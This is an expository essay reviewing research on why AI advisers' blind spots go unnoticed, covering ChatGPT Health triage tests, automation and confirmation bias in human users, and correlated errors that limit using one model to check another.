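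A test with one message and one answer cannot score a conditional plan properly, because the right action depends on what the patient finds out next. By a keyword count, about 60% of the 720 free-text answers to the rewritten messages made going to the emergency department conditional on information the model lacked, and 37% asked the patient a question. The original instructions required the system to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information.

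The 50% error rate may still be at least partly real, and 21% may be too low. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so their free-text advice may have been less urgent than the letters they chose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. Patients also get their advice in prose, and someone who feels only slightly ill may remember "see a doctor today" and forget the condition that should have sent them to hospital. The doctor who checked a sample of the scores rated two such answers as safe, which is reassuring but very little evidence.

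In a companion study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the format effect inside three smaller models. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. Using activity from the part of the prompt that described the patient, the classifier had an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, whether the model was going to answer with a letter or in free text. It did less well with activity from just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that the models represent the urgency in both formats and that the difference arises when they produce the answer, though other differences may have escaped the measurements. Free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model but lowered it by 10 in a larger model of the same family, so no standard correction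 would convert scores from one format to the other.

### What holds for ChatGPT Health and what carries over

The asthma result applies to ChatGPT Health as of January 2026. The forced letter answer cannot fully explain it, because other systems did better under the same instructions. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department for all 16 variants of the asthma case without measurements, while ChatGPT Health chose it for one. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a medical AI system for clinicians, underestimated 12.5% of the emergencies in the same test.

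It is less certain that C was always the wrong answer for asthma. The doctor who checked the replication did not think the emergency department was the only defensible advice for someone who could speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. That is one doctor's opinion against those of three who worked from guidelines. But the objection has some force for the version without measurements, which kept the D label despite lacking the readings that pointed to respiratory failure. The version with those readings is better evidence of a real error, and ChatGPT Health underestimated its urgency in 13 of 16 responses.

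A repeated error on one asthma case is too little evidence to establish a blind spot. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing, but they arrived at this description after seeing the failures, and it also fits ketoacidosis, which the system got right 84% of the time. Some support comes from psychiatry, where Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots written cases and found that they underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). In these errors, their answers often noted that the person was deteriorating badly but justified a lower level of urgency by the absence of a standard warning sign, such as current violence. Emergencies without textbook signs are therefore a reasonable slice to test with new cases.

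The 15 chatbots were right on 94% of psychiatric emergencies but only 20% of cases that needed an assessment within a week, so they did not repeat the pattern of good results in the middle and bad ones at the extremes. Of their errors, 97% were towards more urgent care. The results were much the same when they answered in free text. The comparison with ChatGPT Health is loose, because psychiatric cases may differ from other medical ones and language models wrote these. Still, the results rule out a general claim that chatbots are worst at the extremes.

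ChatGPT Health's resistance to relatives' remarks in clear cases does not carry over either. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ketoacidosis case without measurements, it chose the emergency department in all eight variants without a relative's remark, but in only one of the eight variants with one.

Another finding about ChatGPT Health does not depend on letters. The service is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, but it did so for only 4 of 14 written cases. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The results are better evidence that the alerts are inconsistent than that they are inverted. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses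 when the patient had mentioned a method and in 23 of 96 when the patient had not, and all 23 came from a single scenario.

### What a better test would report

A better test would report results for each illness separately and cover many more illnesses. If a system failed on one in ten kinds of emergency, a test of six kinds chosen at random would include none of the failing ones about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The test would need 29 kinds to bring that chance below 5%. It would also need several descriptions of each illness. When forced to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department for every variant of the original asthma case, but in only 16% of runs on the first replication study's asthma case.

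Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing the same cases with both letter and free-text answers, and reporting how often the judges disagree and whether wrong answers overstate or understate the urgency. They would also report results separately for cases with and without measurements. Most importantly, they would let the model ask questions and give it answers written in advance, so that every model gets the same facts if it asks for them. This would address much of OpenAI's objection and show whether a conditional plan leads to the right advice once the patient has replied.

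Scripted answers still don't capture what real patients say or leave out. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an Oxford study in which people role-played medical scenarios and talked to chatbots about them. Only 43% then chose the right next step. One participant wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot advised going to the emergency department. Another described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase, and a chatbot advised taking aspirin and staying at home. OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the problems. Checking whether it has fixed this one would require a test with real people, because a script would supply the missing detail whenever the model asked for it, and a frightened patient might not.

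## Why people do not notice

People can use an AI adviser regularly and still miss its blind spots, even though its mistakes happen in front of them. Professionals and enthusiasts worked with KataGo for years without discovering its trouble with rings. Most users have a harder job, because most advice, unlike a game of Go, does not end with a score. Besides lacking feedback, people misjudge what an adviser's successes imply, and they often fail to spot a mistake even when they are looking for one.

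### Generalising from success

A person who solves a hard problem can usually solve an easier one of the same kind, so one good answer is a reasonable guide to others. AI systems don't reliably follow this rule, but people tend to judge them by it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer others correctly. They call the pattern behind these predictions the human generalisation function, b(x | x′). It is the probability that a person gives to the model answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

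People decide what to ask a model based on what they believe it can do, so a better model can produce worse results. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user of the first soon learns to give it only arithmetic and gets correct answers. A user of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If that user asks all three kinds of question equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

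To measure the inferences people really make, the researchers asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and used more of those. BERT's predictions had an AUC of 0.81, so the inferences follow fairly consistent patterns.

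The researchers then compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the actual answers of eight models. For each pair of questions, the score was

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the predicted belief, and y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The number α sets how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to trust a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 was the maximum. These are the results for four of the models:

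| Model | User needs 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

A capable model gives more right answers, and these raise people's expectations for other questions, including the ones it will get wrong. Llama-2, for instance, correctly tracked football players who kept swapping positions in one puzzle, then failed on an almost identical one. Of all eight models, GPT-4 had the best score when mistakes did little harm and the worst when they did a lot.

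The reversal is weak evidence. At the 99% threshold, the score is very close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. It was 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for the much weaker Alpaca, and each score came from only 500 pairs of questions, so a gap that small could be chance. Also, nobody in the study chose questions for a model. It is more striking that people would have given GPT-4, on average, a better than 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong.

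These models are now old, but the habit may persist because experience does little to correct it. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes experiments with mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's performance did not correlate with how difficult people found them. People still used human difficulty to predict how it would do, even after seeing many of its results. Raux, one of the researchers, said on the podcast Colloquy that participants overestimated the AI on easier problems and underestimated it on harder ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people also expect an AI system that is good at one thing to be good at others, and that contrary evidence does not fully change their minds.

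Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no significant difference in how people responded to an AI tool's failures on easy and hard tasks. If people judged AI by human standards, the easy failures should have alarmed them more. They showed 577 people the tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones.

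The number of failures affected bids only slightly more than the location of the failures did. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about themselves. Still, their bids fell less than a third as much as the tool's record justified, and they hardly depended on where the tool failed, which is what a user most needs to learn about a blind spot.

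### Too few failures to learn from

The adviser in the earlier worked example is right in 94% of cases overall but only 30% in one slice that makes up 3% of cases. Suppose someone brings it one case a day and finds out the right answer in one case out of five. In a year, they bring it about 11 cases from the slice and get about 8 wrong answers, but they learn of only one or two of these errors.

The number of failures each user learns of will vary around these averages by chance. About one user in five will learn of no failures in the slice all year, and only about one in five will learn of three or more. Even those who learn of three or more have little chance of seeing a pattern, because they will also learn of about three errors on other kinds of case and see the adviser proved right nearly 70 times. A company that pooled the records of 100 users would have about 150 known failures from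 the slice each year, so it could discover a weakness that its members would probably miss on their own.

That calculation assumes that the known outcomes are a random fifth of the total. They often are not, because the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

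In an invented example, 1,000 seasonal workers apply for loans, and 800 of them would repay. The bank follows its adviser's recommendation to approve just 100, and 95 of those repay. In the cases where the bank knows the outcome, the advice was right 95% of the time. But 705 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have repaid, so the adviser was right about only 290 of the 1,000, or 29%. If outcomes were missing at random, a user who kept good records would eventually find the weakness. Here the bank would still see 95% after ten more years of records, because it only learns the outcomes of loans the adviser recommended.

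Medicine has the same problem, though doctors sometimes do find out that the advice was wrong. A doctor who mistakenly sends a patient home on an adviser's recommendation will learn of the mistake if the patient comes back, but may not if the patient goes to another hospital. If the adviser recommends treatment for a disease the patient never had, and the patient gets better on their own, the advice will appear to have worked. The bank could fill the gap in its records by approving a random few of the applications that the adviser would reject, but a hospital can't send seriously ill patients home to test the adviser.

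### Checking less as trust grows

Users who rarely learn outcomes could still catch errors by checking the advice before they act on it, but checking takes effort. Suppose a check always reveals an error. If an adviser is wrong in 6% of cases, a check is worthwhile only when a missed error would be more than about 17 times as bad as the effort of checking (1 ÷ 0.06). If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the threshold is 100 times. Checking a better adviser less therefore makes sense, provided that its errors are evenly spread. But in a group of cases where the adviser is wrong 70% of the time, the threshold is only about 1.4 times, and a user who goes by the average error rate will skip checks where they are most useful.

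People also check less than this kind of calculation would justify. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers had seen two forms of it in aviation and monitoring jobs long before language models. People overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and they acted on incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes measuring the second form by recording people's own judgements first, then counting how often they abandon a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice.

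*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
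|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The comparison is between right and wrong advice, with no group working without advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they had been without advice. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

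Training people to be critical does not fully protect them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

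An explanation can expose an AI's error. ChatGPT Health's explanations sometimes mentioned a danger that its advice did not reflect, and a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. But studies of clinicians mostly suggest that explanations do not protect them from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. A 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that showing doctors a model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers, though the study's estimates were very imprecise.

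Many people suspect that language models make automation bias worse because they write fluently. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly. A direct test would have to give people the same wrong advice in both polished and clumsy prose.

### Confirmation bias

Making people check an AI's work may not overcome automation bias. In two experiments reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people checked, sometimes at length, but did no better than if they had accepted the AI's answers. The experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes and to give it too much weight.

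In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned a language model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its direct answers were correct on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting those direct answers every time.

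People caught some of the model's errors, correctly answering 72 of the 192 questions it had originally got wrong. But their overall score implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions it had got right, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its original answers. In 20 of the 72 conversations where people corrected an error, the model itself had switched to supporting the right answer. In most of the others, people had noticed contradictions in what it told them or worked out the answer by approaching the question in different ways.

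Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the rest when the model's original answer was wrong, though not significantly better overall. This suggests that seeing the case against an answer before settling on it helps, but the researchers had not planned to compare the groups on just the cases where the model was wrong.

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For every question, participants stated how confident they were in each answer, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and updated their confidence. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final judgement. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Participants with the list scored 73%, those without it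 scored 74%, and GPT-4 itself scored 75%.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer, so lack of motivation is not a good explanation. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even though a wrong answer can contain many true statements.

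The experiment does not prove that biased reading was the cause. The questions that GPT-4 got wrong may have been ones on which the available evidence misleads people, whatever they believed beforehand. Comparing people who had seen GPT-4's wrong answers with people who had researched the same questions without them would help separate the two explanations. The experiment included ten people who worked without AI, and they scored 73% overall. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to conclude much from, but there is little sign that seeing GPT-4's answers helped the other group.

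In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had gone beyond a single exchange with the model. Participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. This strategy works well as long as people know the answers to some questions that the model gets wrong, but it requires no skill at spotting the model's errors, and its advantage shrinks as models get more of those questions right.

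### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known demonstration that AI can make skilled people worse at their own work. The study dates from 2023, and a journal version appeared in March 2026. In the experiment, some of the 758 participating consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023.

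About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the steps, worked about 25% faster and received much higher marks for quality.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed. The notes included details that changed how to interpret the figures. The researchers had designed and tested the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone just gave it the instructions and the files.

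| | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 spent less time on the task and were right less often. The training seems to have made this worse, although the difference in accuracy between the two groups with AI could be due to chance. Graders who did not know the right answer scored the reports for coherence. Even among consultants who made the wrong recommendation, those with GPT-4 scored about a point and a half higher than those without. A client reading the reports would therefore have had more trouble spotting a bad recommendation from a consultant who had used AI.

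The result does not show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers chose the task so that GPT-4 would fail it. GPT-4 is also several generations old now, and there is little reason to expect the best current models to fail this task. The result also does not show that the consultants couldn't have learned where GPT-4 was weak, because each of them worked on only one of the two kinds of task and so couldn't compare its performance on both.

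More recent trials show less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined samples with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and in 12 of those 120 (10%) the pathologist adopted the error and was less accurate as a result. In some of the other 108, the pathologist would presumably have been wrong anyway, so wrong advice probably overturned more than 10% of the correct judgements it contradicted. Overall, the system improved diagnoses more often than it made them worse.

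A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues (also summarised in *AI Consilium*) found that doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But they did not clearly do better than the AI alone. This is consistent with the evidence on automation bias. People gain from an adviser's usual accuracy but contribute little in the cases where it fails.

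### When people do learn

Some patterns of error are much easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied what they call a system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In their experiments, people used yes-or-no advice on questions such as whether a product was defective. Three properties affected how well they learned when to overrule it:

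- Parsimony is how simple a rule describes the errors. "Wrong on small boxes" is easier to learn than "wrong on small red boxes and large blue ones".
- Stochasticity is how irregular the errors are. A system that is always wrong on small boxes is easier to learn about than one that is wrong on half of them.
- Dimensionality is how many features each case has. With two features, there are few possible rules to consider. With fifty, a user may never think of the right one.

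People formed accurate expectations of the system when the rule was simple, the errors were consistent and the cases had few features, and they then made better decisions with its help. Language models fit all three conditions poorly. A question in ordinary prose has a great many features, and the errors that the best models still make tend to appear on some attempts and not others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, explains that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable.

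However, an AI system can be predictable without resembling a person. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. Nobody finds this confusing, because the boundary between what it can and can't do is clear.

What people learn about an adviser can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues showed in related work that an update can make a system more accurate while adding errors on cases it used to get right, where users have learned to trust it. In the worked example, someone who knows the adviser's weak slice and uses their own judgement there makes 435 errors in 10,000 cases. Suppose an update cuts the adviser's own errors from 600 to 500, with 20 in the old weak slice and 480 elsewhere. A user who keeps overruling it in that slice will make 45 errors there and 480 elsewhere. The total is 525, which is 90 more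 than before the update, even though the adviser has become more accurate.

A developer can check whether an update has introduced new errors by taking the cases the old version got right and calculating the share that the new version also gets right. Bansal and colleagues found that developers can also reduce such errors by penalising them more heavily than old ones during training, though this may lower overall accuracy. Telling users what has changed is easier, but only if the developer already knows what has changed.

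The most direct remedy is to tell people where an adviser fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera and colleagues told people who were judging reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds how accurate the AI was on particular kinds of case. These descriptions could improve people's decisions by helping them spot the AI's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it was strong.

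A warning of this kind identifies where the model is likely to be wrong, unlike a general notice that AI can make mistakes. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies knew that the model was sometimes wrong, but had no way of knowing when. A specific warning can help even if users apply it imperfectly. If the user in the worked example recognises only half of the cases in the weak slice, they get half of the benefit, making about 518 errors instead of 600. If they also mistake 500 ordinary cases for cases in the slice and rely on their own judgement there, they make about 29 more errors, but still fewer in total than if they had always followed the adviser.

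When nobody has described a weakness, a warning has to be based on the individual case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors. Each doctor assessed six written patient cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, together with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. The design also can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed to the benefit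 or only the traffic light did.

The light may be less useful in practice than in the trial, because errors are rarer. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of its warnings will be justified. If 6% are wrong, only 34% will be, and doctors may start to ignore the light for the same reason they stopped checking the advice.

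The light's colour also depended on ratings by three language models from different families. The researchers had inserted the errors it had to catch, so there was no particular reason to expect the three models to share them. The light can help with an adviser's own mistakes only if the other models don't make the same ones.

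## Why a second AI may miss the same errors

The traffic light in the doctors' trial used other models to catch an adviser's mistakes. People similarly ask a second chatbot the same question, and developers often have one language model check another's output. These checks work well only if the two advisers tend to make mistakes on different cases.

Suppose that two advisers are each wrong in 6% of cases, and that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. Both are then wrong in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of cases, or 36 in 10,000. Now suppose that both are like the adviser in the earlier worked example, which is wrong 70% of the time on a slice with 3% of the cases and about 4% of the time elsewhere. Even if their errors are independent within the slice and independent outside it, the share of cases where both are wrong is

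0.03 × 0.70² + 0.97 × 0.04² ≈ 1.47% + 0.16% ≈ 1.6%

That is about 163 cases in 10,000, and nine tenths of them are in the slice.

On yes-or-no questions, two advisers that are both wrong always agree. When these two agree outside the slice, they are wrong in only about one case in 570. Inside it, both are right 9% of the time and both are wrong 49% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong 84% of the time. Their agreement is therefore weakest as evidence where the user most needs a check. Across all cases, they are right 98% of the time when they agree, so a user who kept count would see no reason for concern.

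The table compares three possible second opinions on the first adviser's 10,000 cases. The third comes from the person in the worked example, who is wrong in 10% of all cases and 15% of those in the slice.

| Second opinion | Both wrong, in the slice | Both wrong, elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser whose errors are unrelated to the first's | 13 | 23 | 36 |
| Adviser with the same weak slice | 147 | 16 | 163 |
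| Person | 32 | 38 | 70 |

The person is a better check on the first adviser than the second adviser is, even though the person makes 1,000 errors alone and the second adviser makes 600. This assumes the person judges each case independently, which confirmation bias makes difficult for anyone who has already seen the advice.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two advisers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

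P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example with the shared slice, ρ is about 0.22, and this seemingly weak correlation is enough to make joint errors more than four times as common.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that corrects for this, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It applies to multiple-choice questions, where a model gives each option a probability.

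The observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of q₁ and q₂, and every question has m options, then

expected agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(m − 1)

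CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum. If two models each give the right one of four options an average probability of 90%, their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they agree 88% of the time, their CAPA is 0.36. If the average probability were 60%, the same 88% agreement would give a CAPA of 0.80, because models that are wrong so often would rarely agree that much by chance. An older measure treated two models as alike whenever both were wrong, whereas CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

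Goel and colleagues used CAPA on 130 models from a public leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to arise just because better models miss only hard questions.

The similarity also affects how models grade each other. When nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a fixed answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

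*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

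Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated advisers would tend to choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the measured overlap. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, and such cases make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve. Neither problem accounts for all of the overlap, but both could exaggerate the trend. The models in both studies are also now old.

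A panel of more recent models doesn't look much more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of judges on a nine-model panel. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. Adding more judges of this kind would never raise the result above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges labelled something a contradiction when it wasn't, a pattern someone could test on new items.

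Voting does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user wouldn't know which one to believe. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors. Another likely reason is that a simple majority counts the weakest and strongest models equally.

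### Objects without texture

Vision networks seem to share a weakness on pictures in which only an object's overall shape identifies it. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), an article from the Swiss news outlet Südostschweiz, describes a study in the journal *iScience* in which Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in design and training method. The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed its outline. When only the silhouette could identify the object, every network did worse than the human participants.

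It is unclear from the news report whether the networks failed on the same silhouettes. If they failed on different ones, a second network would correct some of the first one's errors. But in the worked example, the advisers' high error rates within the slice are enough to make joint errors common, even if the advisers have no particular tendency to fail on the same cases.

Other experiments support this conclusion. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* used pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. Five leading networks identified the object by its shape in 35% of trials, while people did so in 87%. The researchers told people whether to judge shape or texture but gave the networks no such instruction. This can't explain the whole gap, because people's score for shape was also higher than the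 networks' combined score for shape and texture (61%).

The weakness may be shrinking. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people and over 1,000 models on objects drawn as broken outlines. Most models did barely better than chance, but those trained on about five billion examples began to approach human accuracy. Two models trained on that scale might check each other's reading of an outline much better than two typical models could. But for most of the networks in these studies, a person would give a more useful second opinion on a silhouette than another network would.

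### Choosing a different kind of model

The obvious precaution is to get the second opinion from another company's model. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. For each model, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They then measured how often the probes for two models both accepted the same false claim.

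With one type of probe, the errors of models from the same family had a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower for different families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters a great deal, but whether they come from different families is a poor guide to choosing them.

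Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. By the formula, 9.8% of false claims are then accepted by both models. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers it further, to 6.3%. A second adviser's accuracy therefore matters as well as its origin. Where the first adviser has a known weak slice, the relevant figure is the second adviser's accuracy on that slice.

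### When a second opinion does help

Models with different strengths can correct each other. Goel and colleagues tested this by training larger models on labels from smaller ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 language tasks. On average, the larger models became 7.4 percentage points more accurate and overtook the smaller ones. They gained more when the two models' mistakes were less alike, although much of that relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy between the models. The smaller models correctly answered some questions that the larger models still got wrong after training on correct labels. When the larger models trained on the smaller models' labels instead, they got 42% of these questions right.

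Agreement is also better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. In the shared slice, when the two advisers agreed, they were wrong 84% of the time because the questions had only two possible answers. If two wrong advisers gave the same wrong answer only a tenth of the time, that figure would drop to 35%. This may be why *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models can identify correct answers to reasoning problems better than process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution. No measure of agreement can detect the errors when every model gives the same wrong answer, and the paper calls the share of such problems the "shared-error floor".

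People may add more independent information than another model does, but the evidence is mostly indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, and some questions produce more correlated errors than others. For example, a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, however independently they reasoned. This large gap would be more convincing if people and models had answered the same questions.

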